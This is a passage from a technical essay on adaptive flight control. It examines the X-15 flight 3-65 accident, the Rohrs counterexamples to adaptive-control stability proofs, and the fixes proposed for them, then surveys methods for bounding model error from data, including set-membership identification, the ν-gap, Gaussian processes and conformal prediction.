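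At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments. He then rocked the wings as planned for an experiment, but went past the specified angles, and the nose began to drift to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which he re-engaged within about five seconds. The aircraft passed its peak altitude, about 261,000 feet by the flight controller's account, at 10:32:51. Ten seconds later the controller told Adams his heading looked good.

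At 10:33:05 Adams switched to a separate stick that operated the rockets directly. His main attitude instrument was in a rarely used mode, but his inputs fitted its normal mode, so he apparently misread it and turned the aircraft further from its path. By the time the aircraft had fallen to 240,000 feet it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01.

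The rapid rotation and Adams's large commands hid the signals that would have lowered the gain, so all the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin near 120,000 feet and entered an upside-down 45° dive. At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20° at their full speed of 26 degrees per second, or about one cycle every 1.5 seconds. The gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but the oscillation prevented the gain changer from reducing it. With the tail saturated, Adams had no effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation began. Orr, Statler and Barshi write in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014) that the accelerations had incapacitated Adams by then.

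### Competing explanations

Before it began to oscillate in its last minute, the X-15 had already been through a spin, which started for reasons other than the adaptive control system. Popular accounts focus on the last minute. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), for example, says that the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate until it broke up.

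According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the official accident board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical tests of future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They hold that the arcing set off the accident and that Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also blame the MH-96 for the limit cycle and say that Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the system off when he took manual control.

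Thompson and Welsh took a middle position in 1970, writing that the system "functioned as designed" but that the design had not accounted for this combination of conditions. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have avoided the final oscillation. But Thompson and Welsh did not excuse the adaptive feature, since it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises.

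Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), blame the crash on the missing stability proof. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and an automatic controller in place of the pilot. After 80 seconds they reduced the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° in heading, paused near its peak altitude, left its path, and entered a spinning dive in which the adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

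They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which starts from linear-quadratic gains computed at ten points along the flight path and adds a correction that adapts to lost control effectiveness. It also subtracts the part of the tracking error caused by actuators at their limits, so that it does not adapt to that part. With the same 80% loss, this controller completed the flight almost as well as with no failure. Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such a controller all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

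The evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. An 80% loss on one tail surface is a guess about the effect of the arcing, and it is exactly the kind of error the new controller was built to handle. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript because they believed no flight recordings were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published some in 1970. Their model has four control inputs (the engine, two tail surfaces and the rudder) but no reaction control rockets, so it cannot represent the loss of those rockets above the atmosphere. The actuator limits they describe are on position. If the simulation had no rate limit, its limit cycle had a different cause from the real aircraft's, and the stability proof would not cover the real aircraft's limit cycle.

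### What the model left out

In 2014 NASA reviewed the accident again in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al.), which aimed to settle the remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems, including its adaptive control system, had failed. A 2017 analysis in the *Journal of Aircraft* concluded that adaptation was not a causal factor. It attributed the final oscillation to a lightly damped mode of the aircraft (a natural oscillation that dies out slowly) combined with structural filters that engineers had designed without accounting for rate saturation.

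The X-15's earlier history makes this plausible. The ordinary, non-adaptive damping system also had problems with oscillation. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962), which covers the programme's first 45 flights, reports that the aircraft was lightly damped in all axes with the dampers off. It also describes a limit cycle, mainly in roll, when the air pressure on the aircraft was high. A lightly damped aircraft relies on its control system for damping, and a delay in the control response can feed the oscillation instead. The notch filters added a delay at every amplitude, and rate saturation added more as the oscillation grew. A fixed-gain controller with the same filters and a similar gain would have had both delays.

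Barshi and colleagues' point about switching the system off doesn't contradict this, because switching it off would have removed both the filters and the adaptive gain. Thompson and Welsh's account is harder to reconcile with it. They say the gain was too high for the thickening air and a working gain changer would have lowered it. The two accounts differ on whether the loop could still have oscillated at that lower gain. In the example plant it could, at any k between 7.6 and 17, but the X-15's actual numbers can't be inferred from that example.

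The common account is still wrong to blame adaptation itself. Adaptive controllers can become unstable through their own adjustment, as the next section explains, but the MH-96's gain had a fixed maximum and reached it because large signals masked the signal used to adjust it. On either account, the engineers relied on a model of the loop in which the actuators kept up with their commands, even though they had measured the rate limit, seen it take away roll control in flight and slowed the servos because of it. The same kind of omission can make a fixed controller fail, as in the loss of NASA's X-43A, which a later section describes.

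The designers also failed to account for electrical noise. They assumed that any signal in the gain changer's frequency band came from a loop close to instability. Noise from the wingtip experiment violated that assumption, and the system lowered the gain. This is normally safe, and was unsafe here only because the designers had connected the reaction controls to the same gain.

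## The Rohrs counterexamples to adaptive control

The MH-96 on the X-15 adjusted its gain by a rule that nobody had proved stable. By 1980 control theorists had adaptive controllers with stability proofs. Simulations soon showed these controllers going unstable on a plant that an ordinary fixed gain controls easily. The proofs were correct, but they assumed things about the plant that aren't true of any physical machine.

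### The MIT rule

Model-reference adaptive control (MRAC) uses a reference model, a system that responds to commands the way the designer wants the plant to respond. The controller adjusts its own gains to reduce the error e = y − y_m between the plant's output y and the reference model's output y_m.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed an early adjustment rule in the late 1950s. The MIT rule moves a gain θ in the direction that reduces e²:

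dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ,

where the adaptation gain γ sets the speed. Suppose the plant is b/(s² + s + 1) with b unknown and positive, the reference model is 1/(s² + s + 1), and the controller is u = θr. The derivative ∂e/∂θ is then proportional to y_m, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γ e y_m, with b absorbed into γ. For a constant command r, the closed-loop polynomial is s³ + s² + s + γbr², and the Routh test requires γbr² < 1. With γ = 0.5 and b = 1, the controller works for a command of 1 and diverges for a command of 1.5. Tests with small commands would not reveal the problem.

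Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists this rule's unpredictable failures among the reasons practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

### The stability proof

Later update laws came from Lyapunov functions. Take the nominal model 2/(s+1) with the controller u = k_r r − ky and the reference model 3/(s+3). The plant matches the reference model exactly if k = 1 and k_r = 1.5. The controller doesn't know these values and adjusts its gains by

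dk/dt = γ e y, dk_r/dt = −γ e r.

Let V = e²/2 + [(k − 1)² + (k_r − 1.5)²]/γ. The gain-error terms cancel in the derivative of V, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V therefore never increases, so the gains stay bounded, and a further argument shows that e goes to zero. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) give a proof of this kind in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* and note that the gains need not approach their ideal values.

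The proofs of around 1980 extended this result to higher-order plants. They assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree (its number of poles minus its number of zeros) and an upper limit on the number of poles, and that no disturbance acts on the plant. But Rohrs (1982) points out in *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that real plants always contain small delays and high-frequency dynamics, so no upper limit on the number of poles exists. The test plant that Rohrs and his colleagues used has a relative degree of 3, while its nominal model has a relative degree of 1.

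The relative degree matters because the error equation is a feedback loop. In this loop, the plant under fixed gains turns a wrong gain into an output error, and the update law turns the output error into a change of gain. The update law is passive, so it forms a stable loop with any stable linear part whose phase lag stays safely below 90°, however large the gains are. The nominal plant under fixed gains has one pole, so its lag never reaches 90°. The real plant, under the starting gains of the simulations, lags by 90° at 4.1 rad/s, by 133° at 8 rad/s and by 180° at 16.1 rad/s. Once the lag passes 90°, stability depends on the size of the gains.

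### Two infinite gains

Rohrs and colleagues proved that the update law's gain is infinite. Suppose the error is a sin ωt and the controller multiplies it by a signal w = b + c sin ωt. The product averages ac/2, and the update law integrates it, so the controller's gain keeps changing at that average rate for as long as the sine waves last. Over a time T, the size of the error signal grows in proportion to √T and the size of the gain change in proportion to T^1.5, so their ratio grows in proportion to T, without limit.

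The controller then multiplies the changed gain by w again to compute the plant input. This input contains a sine wave at the original frequency whose amplitude grows as ac²t/2, so the path from the error to the input also has infinite gain.

These two results lead to different kinds of instability. If the loop lags by 180° at ω, the growing sine wave reinforces the error until the loop gain exceeds 1 and all signals grow rapidly. At other frequencies the output may look settled, but a lasting error keeps increasing k until it passes 17.0, the stability limit for a fixed gain with this plant.

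### The simulations

In the simulations the reference model was 3/(s+3), both adaptation gains were 1, and the starting gains were k = 0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Length of plotted run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 s | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 s | stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | unstable |
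| 0 | 3 (constant) | 1120 s | unstable |

In the last run, the command is zero, so y_m is zero and e equals y. The update law becomes dk/dt = y², so k can never decrease. The measured output settles at 3/(1 + 2k), and as k climbs from 0.65 to 17.0 over about 800 seconds, the output falls from 1.30 to 0.09. An operator who watched only the output would see the controller improving until shortly before it failed.

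With a constant nonzero command, the settled output is correct whenever k_r = k + 0.5. Every pair of gains on this line gives zero settled error, so the update law doesn't hold the gains at any particular pair. A sinusoidal disturbance leaves an error of amplitude A, and averaging the update law over one cycle shows that both gains drift up the line at a rate of A²/4. At this rate, k in the fourth run would reach 17.0 after about 590 seconds, close to the 560 seconds plotted. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. A disturbance of 0.05 instead of 0.5 would therefore take about 16 hours to cause instability.

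*Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) reported instability from disturbances with amplitudes below 0.00001. In the 1983 report, Rohrs and colleagues thanked Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotović for finding errors in those simulations and used the much larger disturbances in the table. By the averaging estimate, the smallest sinusoidal disturbance that caused drift in the 1982 version, 0.000008 at 5 rad/s, would take more than 300,000 years to destabilize the loop. The corrections did not change the mechanism of instability, but they made it much less of a concern for small disturbances.

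Rohrs and his coauthors also softened their conclusions. In 1983 they wrote that the existing adaptive algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted the algorithms where the designer could guarantee stability in some other way, for example by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

### Åström's reply

The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström with the 1985 paper of Rohrs and colleagues. Åström did not think infinite gain explained the whole problem. In his explanation, a constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. The gains can then end up anywhere on a curve, and disturbances move them along it. He had supported this account in 1983 with averaged equations for the gains, which have a line of equilibria for a constant command and a single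 equilibrium for a sinusoidal one.

For the example plant this point can be calculated exactly. The output matches the reference model at frequency ω only if

k = (548 + 28ω²)/458 and k_r = 3(259 − ω²)/458.

| Frequency of the command (rad/s) | k | k_r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 5.11 | 1.28 |
| 16.1 | 17.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 25.7 | −0.92 |

At 16.1 rad/s, the only gains that remove the error lie exactly on the stability boundary, and at higher frequencies they are unstable. Below 16.1 rad/s they are stable, and slow adaptation that starts nearby converges to them, which is consistent with the stable run at 8 rad/s.

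Åström summed up his remedy as "don't fit a model to bad data". It requires persistent excitation, meaning a command that varies enough to determine all the adjustable gains. The variation must be strong enough to outweigh noise and at frequencies where the model is accurate. If the command doesn't vary this way, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

Rohrs and colleagues had already considered excitation and warned that it would not always solve the problem, because an excited system may tolerate only an extremely small model error or disturbance. Åström's account explains the simulations better, since it also covers the run that stayed stable. But the practical warning still holds, because an autopilot doesn't choose its commands and receives a constant one on a long straight flight. Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control,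 and treats it as one of several failures that have explanations and remedies.

Another failure on Anderson's list is bursting. When the drifting gains make the loop unstable, the resulting oscillation excites the plant, which can give the update law enough information to move the gains back to stable values. The excitation then dies out with the oscillation, and the drift can start again. An engineer may see months of good behaviour interrupted by short, violent oscillations with no obvious cause.

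### Repairs and what they assume

Most repairs change the update law so the gains can't drift indefinitely. We can compare these repairs on the run with zero command and a constant disturbance of 3, where dk/dt = y² and y = 3/(1 + 2k).

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is smaller than a threshold. With a threshold of 1, k stops at 1.0. With a threshold of 0.05, k would not stop until 29.5, far beyond the stability limit. To choose the threshold, the designer therefore needs to know how large an error the disturbance can cause.

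The σ-modification makes the gains leak towards zero, so dk/dt = y² − σk. With σ = 0.075, k settles at about 2.8. A σ below about 0.0004 would not keep k under 17.0, so this fix also depends on the size of the disturbance. The leak continues even without a disturbance, and can then make the controller worse. With a constant command of 2, the gains move to k = −0.25 and k_r = 0.25. The settled output is still within 1% of the command, but with these gains the loop responds about six times more slowly than the reference model and doubles any constant disturbance. The e-modification reduces this problem by making the leak proportional to the size of the error.

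Projection keeps each gain within a range chosen in advance. The range has to include suitable gains and exclude dangerous ones. Every positive k is safe on the nominal model, so a designer using only that model has no reason to set the upper limit below 17.

| Repair | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Persistent excitation | where in frequency the model is accurate, and how strong the disturbances are |
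| Dead zone | the largest error that disturbances can cause |
| σ-modification | roughly how large the disturbances are |
| Projection | a range of gains that is both sufficient and safe |

Engineers turned to adaptation partly to avoid needing this knowledge in advance. The repairs still require less than a complete model, and a rough bound on a gain is often easier to obtain than an accurate coefficient.

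### L1 adaptive control

Hovakimyan and colleagues argue that these modifications limit the drift without correcting the architecture. Their alternative, L1 adaptive control, treats every difference between the plant and the reference model M as an unknown extra input q. A predictor runs a copy of the reference model with an estimate of q, and a fast update law corrects the estimate whenever the predicted output differs from the measured one. The controller then subtracts the estimate after a low-pass filter C has removed its high frequencies:

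u = r − C(s)q.

Proponents of L1 adaptive control argue that its filter lets the estimate change quickly without reducing robustness, because those rapid changes don't reach the plant. The method takes its name from the L1 norm, the largest ratio between the peak of a system's output and the peak of its input.

The stability theorem requires the designer to choose C and M so that a transfer function containing the true plant is stable and an L1-norm condition holds. With M = 3/(s+3) and a first-order filter, this transfer function is stable for the example plant at filter bandwidths up to about 33 rad/s, but for the nominal model it is stable at every bandwidth. Choosing the filter therefore requires the same information about missing dynamics as choosing a fixed gain.

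A common criticism of L1 control is that fast adaptation turns it into an ordinary linear controller. This is easy to check when M = m/(s+m) and C = c/(s+c). As the adaptation gain grows, the estimate approaches the q that exactly explains the measured output, which is y/M − u. Substituting it into the control law gives

u = r − (c/m)y + c∫(r − y)dt,

a proportional-integral controller with fixed gains. The published theory points the same way, since it proves that the adaptive system stays close to an ideal nonadaptive one. For certification this may be an advantage, because engineers know how to compute the margins of a fixed linear controller. But it also means that when L1 control passes a test that defeats MRAC, the fixed controller it approximates may deserve much of the credit.

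### The counterexample as a flight test

Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, turned the counterexample into a test for a small unmanned aircraft. The team included Lena Valavani, who had worked on the original simulations. An adaptive controller modified the turn-rate commands sent to a commercial autopilot, and software added dynamics that the team treated as unknown when designing the controller. They tuned the MRAC and L1 controllers to tolerate the same delay, about 0.15 seconds. The L1 controller had an adaptation gain of 30,000 and a filter bandwidth of 0.6 rad/s.

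In simulations with the real autopilot hardware, the added dynamics gave the system a 180° lag at 1.6 rad/s. MRAC tracked commands at 0.1 and 0.5 rad/s. At 1 rad/s it produced a burst of about 20 seconds, with commands of up to ±100 degrees per second, and then recovered. At 1.6 rad/s its gains drifted and the loop became unstable. The aircraft would probably have been lost if the autopilot had not limited the commands it passed on. With the e-modification, the system stayed stable but tracked poorly even at low frequencies. The L1 controller tracked well at 0.1 rad/s and less well above its filter's bandwidth, as the theory predicts.

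Another simulation locked the left aileron at −6°. MRAC recovered in about 20 seconds, but went unstable when the aileron was released. The L1 controller recovered from each change in about 15 seconds. The unmodified autopilot had also recovered from the locked aileron in about 20 seconds, so this test gives little reason to add either adaptive controller.

Xargay and colleagues report that flight tests confirmed the L1 controller's stability and predictable behaviour. The tests show that the team's tuning suited the added dynamics, whose frequency response the team had measured, but not how the controller would respond to unmeasured dynamics.

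### Margins for adaptive systems

Certification of an aircraft's control system relies on gain and phase margins, but conventional adaptive controllers have no comparable guarantee. Xargay and colleagues cite a proof by Tryphon Georgiou and others that one such controller has a robustness margin of zero, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the plant can destabilize the system. The size of a change here is how much it alters the plant's possible input and output signals.

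Projection can give an adaptive controller a positive margin for unmodeled dynamics. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, a 2011 conference paper by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, presents a proof for plants whose states the controller can all measure. Projection keeps the gains within a known bound regardless of the error, so the rest of the loop behaves like a linear system with changing but bounded coefficients. The signals then stay bounded from every starting state, provided the unmodeled dynamics are stable and weak enough. As in a small-gain test, allowing the gains a wider range reduces the amount of unmodeled dynamics the loop can tolerate.

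The theorem still doesn't cover the plant of Rohrs and colleagues, because it assumes that the effect of the missing dynamics, relative to the input, goes to zero at high frequencies. In their plant, that effect approaches 100%.

Matsutani and colleagues also derive a delay margin, and note that its condition essentially requires a plant that is stable without control. Their derivation uses a formula for the size of a Lyapunov matrix that is correct only for a special class of matrices, which the matrices representing the delay don't generally belong to. For A = [−1 10; 0 −1], the formula gives 0.5, whereas the true value is about 26. The boundedness theorem doesn't depend on this formula, but the delay margin would need a stricter condition.

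## Estimating a bound on model error from data

The guarantees described so far assume an error bound or similar advance knowledge of the plant. Kosut (2001), in *Iterative Adaptive Control*, writes that such a bound is typically a guess, "although an informed one". Measurements can improve the guess, but a finite record doesn't cover what the plant might do later or under other conditions, so any method that derives a bound from data also needs an assumption.

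### Testing a model together with its bound

Model validation checks whether recorded data are compatible with a nominal model and its bound. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, ask whether some model error and some noise, both within their assumed limits, could have produced exactly the recorded output. At a single frequency this is easy to work out. Let P be the nominal model, u the input, W the bound on relative error and σ the bound on noise. A suitable error and noise exist if and only if

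|y − Pu| ≤ W|P||u| + σ.

The section on H-infinity design considered a false 10% bound for the plant of Rohrs and colleagues. At 1 rad/s, a sine wave of amplitude 1 gives an output that differs from the model's by 0.185, while the bound accounts for 0.141. If σ is 0.1, the total allowance is 0.241 and the bound passes the test. With an input ten times stronger, the difference is about 1.85 and the allowance only 1.51, so the test refutes the bound. At 0.5 rad/s the true error is 6.5%, which is within the bound, so no input at that frequency will refute it, however strong.

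As with any uncertainty set, data can refute the model but never confirm it, so Smith and Doyle call "validation" a misleading term. But their test needs no assumptions about the physical system, since the limits are part of the model. They also suggest running it while the machine operates. If explaining new data requires steadily larger errors, a part may be wearing out, and a sudden jump in the errors may indicate a fault.

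An engineer can attribute a mismatch between model and data entirely to noise or entirely to model error. In the example, the mismatch at amplitude 1 could come from noise of 0.185 alone or from a model error of 13% alone. The choice matters because only model error threatens the loop's stability. Repeating the test at a higher amplitude separates the two, because only the model error's contribution grows with the input.

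Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, test a model against recorded sequences of inputs and outputs instead of frequency responses. If the model error may vary with time, an error with gain at most δ could have turned the signal v into the signal z if and only if, at every moment, the energy of z so far is at most δ² times the energy of v so far. After the last sample, only the assumed gain δ restricts the output.

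### Fifty samples of an impulse response

Suppose an engineer feeds a single pulse of size 1 into a linear sampled system and records the outputs h₀ to h₄₉ without noise. Later outputs are sums of past inputs weighted by these numbers, so the record determines the effect of the 50 most recent inputs. The effect of older inputs depends on values the engineer didn't record. If the input never exceeds 1, the resulting error is at most

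R = |h₅₀| + |h₅₁| + |h₅₂| + …

R also bounds the magnitude of the error's frequency response at every frequency, so it can be used in a small-gain test. For an additive error, the test requires |K/(1 + KP)| to be less than 1/R at every frequency, where K is the controller and P is the nominal model.

To get a number for R, the engineer has to assume something about the unrecorded values. If |h_k| is at most 0.9^k, then R is at most 0.9⁵⁰/(1 − 0.9), or 0.05. With other decay factors the result is very different:

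| Assumed limit on the response | Largest remainder R | Limit on \|K/(1 + KP)\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9^k | 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.98^k | 18 | 0.055 |
| 0.999^k | 951 | 0.001 |

A recorded value above 0.9^k would refute the first row. But if all 50 values are below 0.9^k, they are also below 0.98^k and 0.999^k. The data therefore give a lower limit on the decay factor, but the guarantee needs an upper limit. Finite data can bound unmodeled dynamics only when combined with an assumption that the data don't test.

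A recycled stream in a chemical plant can come back after a long delay, so a response that falls below 0.006 by sample 49 and returns at 0.36 one sample later is less contrived than it may seem. Slow modes are a more common problem. Suppose the true response is 0.9^k + 0.01 × 0.999^k and the measurement noise can reach 0.01. The second term is never larger than the noise, so the 50 samples are consistent with its absence. However, it adds 9.5 to R and doubles the system's settled response to a constant input. A test with a constant input lasting several thousand samples would reveal it, but an engineer would run one only after suspecting a slow mode.

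### Set-membership and H-infinity identification

Set-membership identification computes the set of all systems consistent with both the data and the prior assumptions. *H∞ set membership identification* (Milanese and Taragna, 2005) states that no finite error bound can be derived without prior assumptions about the system and the noise. With such assumptions, the engineer picks a nominal model, and the error bound at each frequency is the largest distance between that model and any system in the set. For the prior |h_k| ≤ Lρ^k, linear programs approximate this distance as closely as desired, with a correction for the unrecorded values that has the same form as R. If the set is empty, the assumptions are inconsistent with the data.

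In *Optimal Asymptotic Identification Under Bounded Disturbances* (1990), Tse, Dahleh and Tsitsiklis assume only that the plant is stable and that the noise never exceeds δ. They measure the error by the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated impulse responses. With a suitable input, the estimate of any stable plant eventually comes within about 2δ of the truth, but the engineer can't tell when. After any fixed number of measurements the error can still be arbitrarily large, because the data don't constrain the later part of the response. If the engineer also knows a limit on how slowly the response decays, they can calculate in advance how long the experiment has to be.

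The input contains every finite sequence of +1s and −1s. If two candidate plants both fit the data, then at some point the signs of the input match the signs of the differences between their responses. The absolute differences then add up in a single output, so their sum can be at most 2δ. The engineer doesn't know these signs and has to try every pattern. For a response of 50 samples there are 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis (1995), in *Fundamental limitations and Capabilities of Robust Identification and Adaptive Control*, report a proof that the experiment length must grow exponentially with the length of the response, even for an error several times δ. They conclude that the standard worst-case assumptions are too conservative to be practical.

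H-infinity identification aims to bound model error in the norm that H-infinity design uses. In *Control oriented system identification*, Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett (1991) assume a lower limit on the plant's stability, an upper limit on a gain associated with the plant, and an upper limit on the noise. Their procedure is to measure the plant's response to sine waves at a finite number of frequencies and construct a transfer function from the measurements.

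Together, the limits on stability and gain bound the impulse response by Lρ^k, which limits how much the frequency response can change between test frequencies. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, it changes by at most 90 per radian. If the test frequencies are 0.01 radians per sample apart, the response at any frequency in between is within 0.45 of a measured one. With ρ = 0.98, the slope can be 2450 and the difference 12, enough to hide a sharp resonance. *Worst-case system identification in H∞* (Chen, Nett and Fan, 1992) gives a method for checking the assumed values against the data. Like other validation tests, the method can show that the values are inconsistent with the data but can't prove them correct. The paper also gives an algorithm whose worst-case error is at most twice the best achievable.

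### Treating the model error as random

In *Quantifying the Error in Estimated Transfer Functions*, Goodwin, Gevers and Ninness (1992) object to hard bounds. A bound on noise must include rare outliers, and a worst-case analysis then treats the noise as if it could be that large at every moment, so the resulting bound on model error is too wide. They propose stochastic embedding, which describes the unmodeled part of the impulse response as random, with a variance such as αλ^k. The engineer chooses the form of the variance and estimates α and λ from the data by maximum likelihood. The result is a confidence region for the frequency response instead of a guaranteed bound.

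They describe the advantage as replacing a quantitative assumption with a qualitative one, and report that in simulations the precise form didn't seem essential as long as the missing dynamics were stable. This helps when the record is long enough to include most of the response. In the impulse-response example, though, estimating λ doesn't remove the difficulty. If the 50 values fall roughly as 0.9^k, the fitted variance falls as 0.81^k and implies a small remainder whether or not a slow mode exists, so the extrapolation depends on the assumed form.

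### A model that suits one controller and not the next

Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002), in *Model validation for control and controller validation*, argue that an engineer can't judge a model's quality without considering its purpose. For example, the plant 100/(s+1) is stable without control, while 100/(s−1) diverges. Under proportional feedback with k = 1, their closed-loop poles are −101 and −99, so the two loops behave almost identically.

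The ν-gap metric, which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in 1993, measures distance with feedback in mind. For two plants with one input and one output, it is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) √(1 + |P₂|²)).

This formula holds if the plants pass a test that compares their numbers of unstable poles with the number of times a certain curve circles the origin. Otherwise the ν-gap is 1, its maximum. The ν-gap between the two plants above is 0.02.

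The margin of a controller C on the nominal model P is the smallest value over frequency of |1 + PC| / (√(1 + |P|²) √(1 + |C|²)). C stabilizes every plant whose ν-gap from P is less than this margin. The ν-gap between the nominal model 2/(s+1) and the plant of Rohrs and colleagues is 0.21, whichever controller is used. For a constant gain C = k, the margin is 0.45 at k = 2, so that controller is guaranteed to stabilize the plant. The guarantee ends at k of about 4.7, where the margin falls to 0.21. At k = 5 the margin is 0.196, too small for the guarantee, although the real loop is stable. At k = 20 the margin is 0.05 and the real loop is unstable.

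Gevers and colleagues extend the ν-gap to a whole uncertainty set by taking the largest gap between the nominal model and any member. The smaller this gap, the more controllers designed on the model are guaranteed to stabilize the whole set. They obtain the set by fitting a model with as many coefficients as the true system, which gives a region that contains the true coefficients with, say, 95% probability. This assumes the engineer knows the order of the true system. They warn that with a weak input and few data the region is so large that almost any model passes validation.

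Some engineers alternate between identification and control. They collect data with the current controller, fit a new model, design a new controller and repeat. Kosut explains that even with unlimited data this process generally doesn't reach the best controller, since each model fits the behaviour under the previous controller. Anderson and Dehghani (2007), in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, list unplanned instability among the difficulties of such schemes and say that mitigating strategies now exist. One approach, inspired by how people learn to windsurf, starts with a low-gain controller and gradually widens the range of frequencies as the model improves.

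### Limits on slope and Gaussian processes

For a nonlinear system the engineer wants to bound an unknown function f, for example the force on a vehicle as a function of its speed. Milanese and Novara (2002), in *Set Membership Estimation of Nonlinear Regressions*, assume no particular formula for f, only a limit on its irregularity and on the noise. If the slope is at most γ and the noise at most ε, each measurement y_k at a point x_k gives

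y_k − ε − γ|x − x_k| ≤ f(x) ≤ y_k + ε + γ|x − x_k|.

The tightest bounds at x are the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Novara, in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, chooses γ and ε using a curve that gives the smallest γ consistent with the data at each noise level, so the data again provide only a lower limit on γ.

Suppose noise-free measurements at intervals of 0.1 fall exactly on the line f(x) = x. The measured slopes are all 1, and a cautious engineer doubles that value to set the slope bound γ = 2. The resulting bounds allow f to differ from the line by at most 0.075. But a narrow peak of height 0.5 between two measurements, which would require a slope of about 10, would not appear in the data.

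Gaussian process regression, which many learning-based controllers use, replaces the slope limit with a limit on a function norm. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, which describes how strongly the values at two points are correlated, and the method gives a predicted mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) at every point. Without measurement noise, the error satisfies

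|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ B s(x),

where B is an upper limit on the norm of f in a function space determined by the kernel. The norm is larger for functions that are larger or vary more rapidly. With noise, the factor in front of s(x) becomes larger but still contains B.

With the common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and a single measurement, f(0) = 0, the standard deviation at x = 1 is 0.80. The bound is B times this, which is 0.80 if B = 1 and 4.0 if B = 5. The measurement is compatible with both values of B, and with every other, because the zero function fits it and has norm zero. More measurements can raise the smallest norm that fits the data, but they never put an upper limit on the norm.

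B is also harder to judge than a slope because it doesn't correspond to anything an engineer can measure. Some simple functions don't have a finite norm. On any interval, the function space of this kernel contains no polynomial except zero, so it excludes the force of an ideal linear spring. Engineers can avoid that problem by subtracting a linear model first, but they then have to guess the norm of the remainder. The bound is most credible when physical knowledge limits how fast the remainder can vary.

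### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of f. An engineer who already has a model records its errors on 99 new measurements, sorts them by size and takes the 95th smallest as the bound. If the 99 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally likely, the next error has the same chance of taking any of the 100 ranks, so it stays within the bound with probability 95%. Exchangeability holds, for example, when all 100 measurements are independent and made under the same conditions.

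Successive errors in a control loop are usually not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. An engineer can restore exchangeability by recording 99 separate runs and using the largest error in each run as its score. The 95% coverage then applies to a whole new run, provided it takes place under the same conditions, including the same controller. But engineers usually want the bound so they can design a different controller, which drives the plant through other states and frequencies, where the model may be worse.

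Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and the new controller doubles their standard deviation. With a large calibration set, the old 95% bound covers only 67% of the new errors. If the controller instead multiplies the standard deviation by 1.5, the bound covers 81%.

One extension handles such shifts by weighting the recorded errors according to how much more or less likely each condition has become. This restores the 95% coverage if the engineer knows those changes, but it can't work for conditions that never occurred in the calibration data. Another extension assumes a limit on the shift itself. If no event's probability changes by more than ε, the coverage is at least 95% − ε. For the doubled errors, ε is 32%, so the guarantee is 63%, close to the true 67%. This replaces a bound on model error with a bound on the change in its distribution, and data from the old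 controller can't test that bound either.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the bound during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slightly otherwise. It brings the long-run share of misses to 5% for any sequence of errors. With an adjustment step of 0.01, the share is within about 1 percentage point of the target after 10,000 measurements, but after 1,000 it could still be off by nearly 10 points. The guarantee covers only the average, so it permits a long series of consecutive misses, which could be enough to lose an aircraft. After such a series the bound can also become infinite, and a controller that needs a finite bound cannot use it.

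### Unfalsified control

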